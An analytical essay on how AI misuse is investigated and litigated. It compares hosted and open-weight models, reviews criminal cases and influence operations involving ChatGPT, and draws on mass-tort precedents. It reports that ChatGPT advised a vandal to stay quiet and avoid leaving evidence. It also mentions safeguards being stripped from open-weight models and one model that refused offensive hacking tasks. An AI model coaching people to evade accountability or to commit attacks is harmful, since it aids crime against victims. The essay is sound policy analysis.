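The provider of a hosted model can sometimes notice preparations for a crime. *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) describes a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida who used the chatbot to plan the kidnapping, sexual assault and murder of his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI. According to *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (Internetua, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, the company's safety systems had detected the messages, and the FBI brought in local investigators, who say the man had also been pursuing the woman by phone and on social media. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports his guilty plea. The court gave him eight years' probation, barred him from contacting her or owning weapons, and ordered him to wear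 an electronic tag for two years. If he had typed the same plans into a model on his own computer, the police would probably have learned about him only if the woman had reported him.

### What an investigator can find

A hosted service usually holds a user's email address or phone number, payment records, the internet addresses they connected from, and their conversations. A court can order the company to hand over these records. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs no account to run it, and the only record of what they asked is whatever the software saved on their own machine.

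| | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who used it | Account details, payments, internet addresses | At most, a record of the download |
| What they asked | Conversations, for as long as the provider keeps them | Only what the user's own machine has saved |
| Where to look | The provider | The user's devices, once police know who the user is |
| Stopping further use | The provider closes the account | Police seize the machine |

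A download record is little help, because a popular model has too many downloaders to treat them all as suspects, and people can share copies.

Records of hosted model use have gaps too. They link a request to an account, which an offender may have stolen or opened under a false name. Providers also delete old conversations, and some let business customers opt out of storage.

Many people who use open-weight models run them on rented servers, because the largest models need more computing power than a home computer has. The company that rents out the server has payment and connection records, but normally doesn't look at what its customers' programs are doing. An offender who wants to avoid even those records has to use a smaller, less capable model at home. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough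 for consumer graphics cards trail the best AI systems by a year or less.

### Convictions in which AI use came to light

In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested Ryuki Hayashi, an unemployed 25-year-old, for making malware with free AI tools in March 2023. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that the program was meant to encrypt victims' data and demand cryptocurrency, and that police believed he had worked on a home computer and a smartphone. He confessed, and The Japan Times (2024) quotes him as saying he wanted to "earn easy money". Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison, and the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three, suspended for four years. Dissent (2024), in *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* on DataBreaches.net, relays reports that he was the first person in Japan convicted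 of a crime involving generative AI. The charge was creating the virus, so prosecutors did not need to show that he had attacked anyone with it.

The American cases are more ordinary crimes. *23-year-old man jailed 121 months for bank robbery planned with ChatGPT* (Agbo, 2026) reports a federal sentence for an armed robbery in Nebraska. Police learned that the robber had used the chatbot when they went through his phone, according to the Swedish report *23-åring använde AI för att planera bankrån* (Karlsson, 2026). In Missouri, a student asked ChatGPT for advice after damaging 17 vehicles, and it told him to stay quiet and avoid leaving evidence, according to *'Don't Admit Anything'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The police now have a transcript of that conversation. The student pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received probation.

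In another case, which is still open, police in Sydney allege that a man used ChatGPT to write code for a breach of court data and that it gave him "coaching", according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence in US Court* (2026) describes a rise in the use of ChatGPT conversations as evidence in US courts.

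In Japan, Nebraska and Missouri, the evidence of AI use seems mainly to have confirmed what a known suspect had done. A phone search would work about as well if the suspect had used a downloaded model and the app had kept its chat history. AI use did not change what prosecutors had to prove, because armed robbery is the same crime whether or not AI helped plan it. The provider's monitoring brought the offender to the attention of the police only in the Florida case.

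These convictions can't show how often people get away with using AI for crime, because they exclude people who used a downloaded model and escaped, and people whose use of AI the police never noticed.

### Bans that no court follows up

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under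 their names.

OpenAI had unusually good evidence about the Russian campaign because the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, which the company could read. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that these files provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

OpenAI did not attribute the Russian campaign to a specific group, though it saw signs of a link to an organisation reported to have taken over the influence work of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. It did not identify the people or organisations behind the Iranian campaign. OpenAI says it gave information on both to the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Even if the authorities can name the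 operators, neither Russia nor Iran extradites its own citizens to the United States, and pitching articles under an invented name may not be a crime.

The operators could therefore expect a ban to do little more than make them open new accounts. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and they had already used virtual private networks to get around that restriction. In August, OpenAI also banned accounts that very likely came from Russia, for a campaign built around a website of copied academic work. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported a ban on two groups of accounts that probably came from China.

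A ban interrupts an operation, and publishing the details warns editors and governments. But an open-weight model can easily write reports and polish articles. If the Russian operators had used one, they would have lost very little, and OpenAI would not have seen their reports.

### How soon a capability can be downloaded

Offenders have more reason to use a hosted model for harder tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, because the best closed models are still ahead. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated the gap at four to seven months. That October, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the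 best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The gap in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

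| Source | Date | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The exact lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown daily since because no better open-weight model has come out. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time between when a capability first exists and its public release may be longer.

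For a few months, then, a new capability is available only from companies that can keep records and close accounts. Criminal cases usually take longer than that. Hayashi was arrested about 14 months after he made his malware, and by then a user could have downloaded a better model than any he had used. So the records can help convict the first people to misuse a capability, but they can't prevent others from later using it through downloaded models, which leave no company records.

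Publishing weights also cannot be undone. The publisher cannot delete other people's copies, and a safer version replaces the old one only for users who choose to switch. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, as AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

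Software projects often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, the downloadable model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks that need only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal could do the same on rented servers without an AI company seeing it.

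### Why the burden of proof favours the riskier release

Victims who can't find the attacker may want to sue the model's developer. A hospital hit by a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used that developer's model, and that the developer's conduct made a difference to the outcome. Ramakrishnan argues that it will often be difficult to show which model was used if the attacker downloaded it, and easier if the developer kept it on its own servers, where it can log use. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to release models for download, even though this leaves them more open to misuse.

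Suppose a developer expects $40 million of harm from misuse if it hosts a model and $100 million if it publishes the weights. Victims can trace the harm to the model in half of cases if it is hosted, but in only 5% if it is published. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $20 million for hosting and $5 million for publishing. Publishing therefore saves the developer $15 million but adds $60 million of expected harm.

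Ramakrishnan argues that negligence partly corrects this, because a court may find it careless to choose the riskier release without a good reason. In the example, a developer that hosts the model with reasonable care owes nothing, while one that carelessly publishes it expects to pay $5 million. The developer now has a $5 million incentive to host, but it will still publish if doing so would bring in $10 million of extra business.

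Shavell's damages multiplier would need to be 20 to offset a 5% chance of liability, but a court could hardly estimate that chance when most of the attacks leave no sign that the model was involved.

Ramakrishnan describes an incentive, but there is no direct evidence that any developer has published weights to avoid lawsuits. Developers have other reasons to publish, such as attracting customers to their other products, and a strong reason not to, since they can charge for a hosted model. Reduced liability is most likely to matter when these reasons are closely balanced.

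### What the publisher could be liable for

Product liability covers only products sold or distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably applies to a company that publishes weights to promote its other business, but almost certainly not to a publisher without a commercial motive. Courts could extend it to non-commercial publishers, but because it covers everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app on a published model might then be liable for the model's defects.

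Negligence is a more promising basis for a claim, since courts sometimes hold a defendant responsible for a crime it made possible. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A publisher of weights gives the model to everyone, which seems a stronger reason to impose a duty than failing to prevent a theft, though a general-purpose model has far more legitimate uses than anthrax. The victim could argue that the developer was careless to publish without testing for dangerous abilities, or to publish at all when hosting the model would have provided most of the benefits.

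The victim would still have to prove causation. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Judge Guido Calabresi, for example, ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This would help a victim who knew which model the attacker had used and needed to show only that the developer's carelessness had made a difference. It would help much less if the attacker could have used any of several similar models, since the victim would not know whom to sue. Each publisher could also argue that without its model the attacker would have used a rival's.

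Even a victim who could prove their case might struggle to collect damages. The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American judgment is hard to enforce in China. The company that first published the weights may also not be the one that made the attack possible, because other people remove models' safeguards and post the modified versions, often under pseudonyms. Those people are more clearly at fault but much harder to find.

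### The case for publishing weights

Many people have good reasons to want a model that no company can monitor or switch off. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights. A hospital can use an open-weight model to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to an outside company. Security staff often need to write an attack to check that a defence works, and a hosted model may refuse to help.

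Hosted records also reduce users' privacy. People may confide in a chatbot as much as in a lawyer, but IBTimes UK notes that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection given to those between lawyer and client. OpenAI could report the man in Florida only because its systems scan what its users write, including users who have done nothing wrong. Logs can also leak, and governments that persecute their critics can demand them, so dissidents have the same practical reason as criminals to prefer downloaded models.

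People who work on these risks disagree most about how much each new release adds to them. Some think the dangerous abilities are already available. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, largely agreed with the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies, which seemed to believe that governments could no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. On this view, one more model changes little, and defenders should concentrate on fixing software faster. The argument is reasonable for a model that is no better than those already available, but weaker for the first model of its kind that anyone can download.

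Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the cyber risks of open models after a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October 2026. Lambert saw the wave as a sign that AI's cyber risks were beginning to materialise, but cautioned that reports of overstretched emergency security teams could mean the system was working, and that thefts from cryptocurrency companies were a poor guide because that industry has always had them.

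Counting crimes is unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. When an attacker uses a downloaded model and gets away, investigators usually won't know that AI was involved, let alone which model. The number of known crimes committed with open-weight models would therefore be low even if the true number were high, so a low count is not good evidence for either side.

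## Harms with many causes: the record of mass torts

A hospital that can't tell which AI model its attacker used has a problem that sick workers and patients have been taking to court for fifty years. They often knew what kind of product had hurt people like them, but could not prove whose product it was, or that they would have stayed healthy without it. Lawyers call these cases mass torts because one product or event has injured many people. The largest mass torts had identifiable victims, rich defendants and, in most cases, decades of medical research. Courts will rarely have as much to work with when an AI harm has many causes.

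### What a victim has to prove

A victim has to prove that the product can cause this kind of injury, which lawyers call general causation, and that it caused this particular injury, which they call specific causation. The civil standard of proof is "more likely than not", so each must have a probability above 50%. Researchers can establish general causation by comparing people who used the product with similar people who did not. They can rarely tell from the same comparison which users the product hurt, because a cancer caused by a chemical usually looks like any other cancer.

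Suppose 60 people in a town would have developed an illness anyway, and a product adds 40 cases. Nobody can tell the two groups apart, so the chance that the product caused any one patient's illness is 40%. If the court requires a chance above 50%, all 100 patients lose their lawsuits and the maker pays nothing. If the product adds 70 cases instead, the chance is 70 out of 130, or 54%, so all 130 patients win and the maker pays for 60 illnesses it did not cause.

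Under proportional liability, a court multiplies each patient's loss by the probability that the product caused it. The table assumes that each illness costs $100,000.

| Cases added to the usual 60 | Chance the product caused a given case | Harm the product caused | Maker pays under the 50% threshold | Maker pays under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
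| 70 | 54% | $7 million | $13 million | $7 million |

Ben-Shahar (1997) explains in *Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of the economics of causation, that the threshold gives makers odd incentives. A maker whose product adds 40 cases can let that number rise to 60 and still pay nothing. Under strict liability, a maker whose product adds 70 would spend up to $13 million to prevent ten cases with a total harm of $1 million, because that would lower the chance that the product caused any given patient's illness to exactly 50% and end the maker's liability. Proportional liability removes both distortions.

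If courts only wanted to minimize the average error in their awards, though, they would do better to keep the threshold. If there is a 40% chance that the defendant caused a $100 loss, a court that awards nothing makes an average error of $40. A court that awards $40 makes an average error of $48, since it underpays by $60 in four cases out of ten and overpays by $40 in the other six. Ben-Shahar credits this argument to Kaye and cites Shavell's reply that liability is meant to reduce accidents, which proportional awards do better. Shavell has the stronger case where money cannot repair the harm. But proportional liability leads to more suits against more defendants, and the court has to estimate the probability instead of deciding only whether it exceeds 50%, which in the example requires knowing that 60 people would have fallen ill anyway.

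### Asbestos

Asbestos fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, decades after a worker breathes them in. Few people develop it without exposure to asbestos, so workers who sued could usually show what had made them ill. They had trouble showing whose asbestos was responsible, because a shipyard insulator might have handled a dozen brands over thirty years and no test could match the cancer to one of them.

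American courts got around this by letting juries hold a manufacturer liable if its product had contributed substantially to the worker's exposure. Ramakrishnan considers asbestos by far the most important example in practice of courts relaxing the requirement to prove cause. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a RAND research institute study, counted about 730,000 claimants up to 2002 and found that at least 8,400 defendants and insurers had paid $70 billion.

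Much of that money did not reach the sick. According to Claims Journal's *Rand Study* (2005), claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, or roughly $40,000 per claimant, while 31 cents went to defence costs and 27 to the claimants' lawyers and related costs. The American Academy of Actuaries (2007) cited estimates that the final cost in the United States would reach $200 billion to $265 billion.

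Johns-Manville, a leading asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Gori Law's guide for claimants, *John Mansville Asbestos Trust Fund*, dates the court's approval of a trust for victims to 1988, so people with a fast-moving cancer waited six years for the bankruptcy to end. Another law firm, Motley Rice, reports that the trust has paid over $5 billion to more than one million claimants, an average of about $5,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *Asbestos Injury Payouts Reach $70 Billion* reports that asbestos suits had driven 66 companies into bankruptcy by the end of 2002.

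The threat of liability did little to restrain asbestos companies while the harm was happening. Letters from the 1930s show executives at Johns-Manville and another manufacturer agreeing to keep evidence of asbestos disease quiet. Mass litigation was forty years away, and a manager who suppressed a study in 1935 could expect to retire before anyone sued. The Los Angeles Times' *Asbestos Suits Become More Widespread* reported that by 2002 RAND's researchers had concluded that the suits no longer deterred companies from putting profit ahead of workers' health. This is probably because the companies paying by then could not undo exposures from decades before.

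### DES

From the 1940s to 1971, American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a vaginal cancer in some of their daughters. The cancer was so rare in young women that the daughters could usually show that DES had caused it. But about 200 companies had sold the same drug, and few daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken twenty years earlier.

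In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman whose mother had taken DES pills while pregnant sue without identifying the maker, as long as she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. A company with 20% of sales would pay $20,000 of every $100,000 award. It would pay in many cases where another company had made the pills, but over thousands of cases its payments would roughly match the harm it had caused.

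New York's highest court adopted a version of this rule in 1989, while courts in several other states, including Illinois, refused. Judges have rarely extended it to other products, because few products are as interchangeable as pills made to the same formula. The companies settled most claims privately, so nobody has a reliable total of what they paid.

Liability came too late to protect the daughters. In 1953 a controlled trial found that DES did not prevent miscarriages, yet companies went on selling it for that purpose for another 18 years. They stopped after the US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors in 1971 not to give it to pregnant women, and the daughters sued after that.

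### Agent Orange

American forces sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange over Vietnam until 1970. It contained dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant, and from 1978 veterans sued the chemical companies that had made it. Unlike the asbestos workers, they could not show what had made them ill, because their cancers and nerve disorders, and their children's birth defects, also occur in families that never went near Vietnam. Most also had no records of how much of the herbicide they had been exposed to.

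Seven companies settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before trial. Judge Jack Weinstein approved the settlement although he thought the evidence of causation was weak, and in 1985 he dismissed the claims of veterans who had opted out. Payments began at the end of the 1980s, after appeals. About 52,000 veterans or survivors, half of those who applied, received an average of around $3,800.

In 1991, Congress did what the court could not and passed a law that frees Vietnam veterans from having to prove the cause of certain diseases. The government instead presumes that those diseases come from their service. The suits could not have changed how the military used Agent Orange, because the first was filed about eight years after the spraying ended.

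### Tobacco

Smokers with lung cancer could easily meet the 50% threshold. Smoking multiplies the risk of the disease at least tenfold, so the chance that cigarettes caused a heavy smoker's lung cancer is above 90%. Yet for about forty years after the first suit in 1954, the cigarette companies paid no damages to smokers. They disputed the science, outspent the claimants' lawyers and persuaded juries that smokers had chosen the risk.

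State governments broke the pattern by suing for their own losses. Mississippi sued first, in 1994, for the cost of treating poor smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Unlike the smokers, the state had not chosen to take the risk, and it could use statistics to estimate what share of its medical bills came from cigarettes without proving that smoking had caused any one patient's illness. Florida passed a law to allow this kind of proof. The companies settled with four states and then, in November 1998, with the other 46 for about $206 billion over 25 years, so no court had to decide whether the statistics would have been enough.

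The tobacco companies gave up billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and the largest ones raised prices by about 45 cents a pack almost immediately. The share of American high-school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. Rising taxes and public campaigns contributed to the decline, but the price increase is what Shavell's theory predicts when a seller has to pay for the harm a product does. The increase came more than thirty years after the government's 1964 report that smoking causes lung cancer.

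### Opioids

Purdue Pharma began selling the painkiller OxyContin in 1996. In 2007 it pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the risk of addiction, and the company and three executives paid about $635 million. In 2020 it pleaded guilty again, to offences that had continued for a decade after the first plea. The first conviction and fine had failed to deter the company, probably because the drug earned it billions of dollars.

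When Purdue Pharma filed for bankruptcy in 2019, it faced more than 2,600 lawsuits, and creditors later claimed over $40 trillion (Wolf, 2025, *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*). In June 2024, the US Supreme Court rejected the company's first settlement, which would have protected its owners, the Sackler family, from further suits (Fortune, 2024, *The Supreme Court just rejected a deal with the maker of OxyContin*). A new $7.4 billion settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, ten years after the states began investigating (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid*). The family will pay up to $7 billion of it over 15 years.

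Individual opioid victims have to show that Purdue, and not a maker of generic copies, produced the pills. DES plaintiffs also struggled to identify the manufacturer, but some courts let them recover from drug companies according to market share, an option the Purdue victims don't have. The Daily Record's *After waiting years for justice, many Purdue opioid victims are defeated* (2026), a Reuters investigation, explains that doctors usually record the drug and not its manufacturer, and that pharmacies in many states need to keep records for only a few years. The fund's administrator did not ask for proof until May 2025, nearly four years after the deadline for claims.

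ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, found that the first plan would have accepted a sworn statement in place of records, and that the negotiators dropped this option in private talks. About 63,000 of the nearly 140,000 claimants filed evidence. Estimated payments for a death fell from $48,000 to as little as $8,000. By April 2026 the bankruptcy judge, Sean Lane, had rejected more than 40% of the claims.

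The stricter proof changed which victims were paid and how much, but it did not save Purdue or the Sacklers any money, because the victims' fund is a fixed sum of about $865 million. Compensation can change in this way without any change in deterrence, and here it did so at the victims' expense. Opioid suits have produced more than $57 billion in settlements, mostly for state and local governments, but no individual has ever won an addiction suit against Purdue or the Sacklers.

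Nobody will go to prison for Purdue's crimes either. OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) reports that the judge at the company's sentencing in April 2026 said "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence". Prosecutors have never charged the Sacklers, who deny wrongdoing. But in October Judge Lane refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, which is meant to help fund the settlement, according to the Swedish report *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026).

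The companies that distributed the pills have argued in court that they did not cause the harm. The city of Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County sued the three largest distributors in 2017. Beck (2026), in *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*, describes the claim as public nuisance, meaning that wrongful conduct had damaged the whole area. Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors after a trial, an appeals court sent the case back, and Faber ruled for them again in November 2026. According to Jenkins (2026), in *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*, he found that doctors acting mostly in good faith had prescribed too much, that pharmacies had ordered what the prescriptions required, and that distributors had filled bulk orders without seeing any prescriptions.

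Even so, two of the three distributors agreed in December to a proposed settlement of $38 million (Jenkins, *Huntington-Cabell reach proposed settlement with 2 of Big 3 opioid distributors*, 2026). The three companies had earlier promised up to $21 billion to most other American communities. A company may pay a great deal to avoid a trial it would probably win, so the difficulty of proving cause reduces the threat of liability but doesn't remove it.

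### Whether mass torts made later companies more careful

These five cases make deterrence look weaker than it is, because a product becomes a mass tort only when the threat of liability has failed to stop its maker. If a drug company dropped a product after a worrying trial because its lawyers remembered the DES lawsuits, there was no suit and no count of the people who avoided harm.

There is some evidence that lawsuits change what companies sell. American use of asbestos peaked in 1973 at about 800,000 tonnes a year. Use had fallen by more than 90% by 1991, when a federal appeals court struck down most of a government ban, and manufacturers kept abandoning asbestos although many uses were still legal. Limits on workplace dust explain part of the decline, but not why companies gave up legal uses.

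Suits can have this effect even when the claimants cannot prove that the product harmed them. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, withdrew it from the American market because defending suits over birth defects and insuring the drug cost too much. The company won nearly all the suits, and large studies found no link between the drug and birth defects. American women had no approved equivalent until 2013. Companies therefore respond to the expected cost of mass litigation, which may have little to do with how dangerous the product is.

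Settlements also impose lasting rules. The big opioid distributors now have to send data on their orders to an independent clearinghouse, which can spot a pharmacy buying suspicious amounts from several of them at once. A regulator could have required this reporting twenty years earlier.

Mass torts therefore deter the makers of a product's second generation better than the makers of its first. AI developers know what happened to Johns-Manville and Purdue, and their lawyers can warn them. But a careful lawyer would also notice how long the payments took and how many claimants failed to prove causation.

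### AI harms that resemble DES

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts AI harms by how complex they are and how long they take to unfold. In a simple case, ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal. He considered suing for defamation but did not. He was one identifiable victim of one company's model, so at least the source of the false statement was clear.

Fake images and cloned voices come closest to the DES cases. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online, or a company whose accountant obeyed a cloned voice, knows that synthetic media caused the injury but may not be able to discover which of a dozen tools the offender used. A court could follow *Sindell* and make each toolmaker pay according to its market share.

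The pills were identical, but AI tools differ in their safeguards. Suppose two voice services each have half the market, and each leads to 90 frauds a year at $10,000 a fraud. One of them could add a check that the speaker has consented, which would cut its own frauds to 10 and prevent $800,000 of harm. Under market-share liability, its bill would fall by only $400,000, from $900,000 to $500,000, and its rival would save the other $400,000 for doing nothing. A check that cost $600,000 would be worth buying for society but not for the company. Ben-Shahar reports that Marino found this flaw in market-share liability in 1991, and it gets worse as the number of firms grows. With ten equal firms, each would keep a tenth of the benefit of its own care.

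Porat and Stein, whose proposal Ben-Shahar also describes, would put liability on whoever was best placed to prevent the uncertainty about who caused the harm. Under this rule, a voice-cloning service that embedded a reliable hidden mark in its recordings could show that a fraudulent clip had come from somewhere else, and services without marks would share the damages. The rule would give companies a reason to make their output traceable, but it works only as long as fraudsters cannot remove the marks. It also would not help when a tool's publisher is anonymous or cannot pay.

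### Fraud at scale and chatbot conversations

A large rise in fraud is more like the example of the town where the product adds 40 cases to the usual 60. People fell for false emails and telephone calls long before AI. Some of the victims in the 2025 complaints that the FBI linked to AI would have been deceived by a human fraudster anyway, and nobody knows how many. If AI added 40 frauds to every 60, and nothing else distinguished the victims, none of them could show that they would probably have escaped fraud without AI.

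One way around this problem is to find a claimant with many losses, like the states that sued tobacco companies. In Britain, banks have to reimburse many victims of payment fraud. A bank that had paid out on 10,000 frauds could compare the years before and after cloned voices became common, without proving the cause of any one case. It would still need to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in those years. Tobacco researchers had decades of studies comparing smokers with non-smokers, but almost every fraudster can now use AI, which leaves hardly anyone to compare them with.

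Proving what caused one person's harm may be easier in suits over chatbot conversations than in suits over smoking, because smokers had no record of what each cigarette did to them. Some young people died by suicide before chatbots existed, and OpenAI has alleged that Adam Raine had an earlier mental illness. But his family has his conversations with the chatbot, which a jury can read for signs of how it influenced him.

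The family must also show that the company's carelessness, and not just the chatbot, made the difference. Weil argues that this requirement will often defeat claimants, because nobody can trace how one more safety test would have changed a model's answers. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have faced such problems before. For instance, when a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

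### Attacks that use several models

An attacker might use one model to find a software flaw, another to write the program that exploits it and a third to write the emails that deliver it. Dividing the blame is hard even if investigators recover every step. Ben-Shahar illustrates the problem with two fires that merge and destroy a field. One fire alone had a 10% chance of destroying it and the other 20%, but together they had a 50% chance. Rizzo and Arnold proposed to charge each party for its own risk plus half of the extra 20 points from the combination, which would divide the loss 40 to 60. Later scholars mostly rejected the formula, since half is no more logical than any other fraction.

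If two AI models contributed to one attack, courts would face the same question, but nobody would know how much each model had added to the risk. Researchers estimated the risks of asbestos and cigarettes by following thousands of people. There may be only one attack of its kind, which would leave a court without comparable data for dividing liability in proportion to risk.

Courts could instead be as lenient about cause as Judge Calabresi was. Ramakrishnan describes a 1962 case in which a sailor fell overboard and was not missed until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain did not turn back, and nobody could show that a search would have saved him, yet the court held the shipowner liable for the full damages. A jury could reason the same way about a developer that released a model without testing whether it could attack a power grid. But only one captain could have searched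 for the sailor, whereas an attacker may have had several similar models to choose from.

AI developers could use the distributors' defence in Huntington. A developer that sells access to a model in bulk can argue that its business customers decided how to use it, that the customers' users gave the instructions, and that it only filled the orders. The distributors could not read the prescriptions, but a company that hosts its model can read the requests, which weakens the argument. The argument is stronger for a company that published the weights, because it does not see the requests.

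### Harm without an identifiable victim

Some harms leave nobody with a claim to bring, as when years of fake videos lead people to distrust real ones and everyone loses a little. Tran counts this kind of cultural and informational damage among the harms that develop gradually and across borders, beyond what one country's courts can deal with.

None of the solutions from mass torts fits the loss of public trust. Market-share liability divides a known loss among the companies that may have caused it, but nobody has measured this one. The states could sue the cigarette companies over hospital bills they had paid, but no public account records the cost of lost trust. American federal courts also require claimants to show a concrete injury of their own, and a citizen who merely believes less of what they see would struggle to do that. A city could sue for public nuisance, as Huntington did, but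 Huntington lost twice even though it could count its overdoses.

When harm is gradual, there is also no clear moment at which the threat of punishment takes effect. The makers of asbestos and cigarettes were eventually sued by individual patients who had a named illness and a date of diagnosis. A developer whose tools add slightly to general distrust faces no such plaintiff, so its expected liability is close to zero however large the total damage becomes.

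## Harms that cannot be undone

Public trust may recover if fakes become rarer or people get better at spotting them, but some other harms are permanent even when everybody knows who caused them. In *Irreversibility*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) observed that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way, so the word needs a narrower meaning to be useful. "Irreversible" can mean that an act closes off choices people may want later, or that it destroys something unique that money cannot replace.

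### Compensation, deterrence and learning

The legal response to a harm can compensate the victim, deter others from causing the same harm, and show lawmakers what to forbid next. A permanent harm most directly limits compensation. A bank that refunds a stolen payment leaves the customer about as well off as before, but no award to the Raines could bring back their son.

Penalties can still deter harms that cannot be undone, because a defendant has reason to care how large a penalty is whether or not it repairs anything. A developer that expects to pay $10 million for a death has as much reason to be careful as one that expects to pay $10 million for wrecked machinery. But courts tend to set awards for deaths too low. Most American states base them on what the survivors lose, such as the dead person's earnings, and leave out what the life was worth to the person who lived it. Suppose a court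 awards $2 million for a death, while a safety regulator would spend $10 million to prevent one. A safeguard that removes a 1% chance of a death is then worth $100,000 to society but only $20,000 to the company.

Governments and companies can learn from a harm only if they survive it. The Medicare breach took up little more than staff time in Australia, and it led to the proposal for a "failure to prevent" offence. The DES lawsuits came too late to protect the daughters of women who took the drug, but every drug company since has known about them. If a catastrophe destroyed the government, nobody would be left to write a new law.

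| Harm | What people can still repair | Who could bring a case | Can lawmakers use the lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death | The family's financial losses | Relatives and prosecutors | Yes |
| An intimate image that keeps circulating | Websites can remove some copies | The victim and prosecutors | Yes |
| An escaped pathogen | Vaccines or quarantine may end the outbreak | Huge numbers of victims, few able to prove the source | Yes, after the epidemic |
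| The collapse of institutions | Survivors may rebuild over decades | People with good claims and no working court | Only if a government returns |
| Human extinction | Nothing | Nobody | No |

This section orders harms by how much the legal system can still do afterwards, so a leaked picture comes below a death although it is the lesser harm. A death happens once, but an intimate image, real or faked, does new damage whenever someone else sees it. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, requires websites to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps the victim more than a judgment two years later would, but nobody can delete the copies that strangers have saved.

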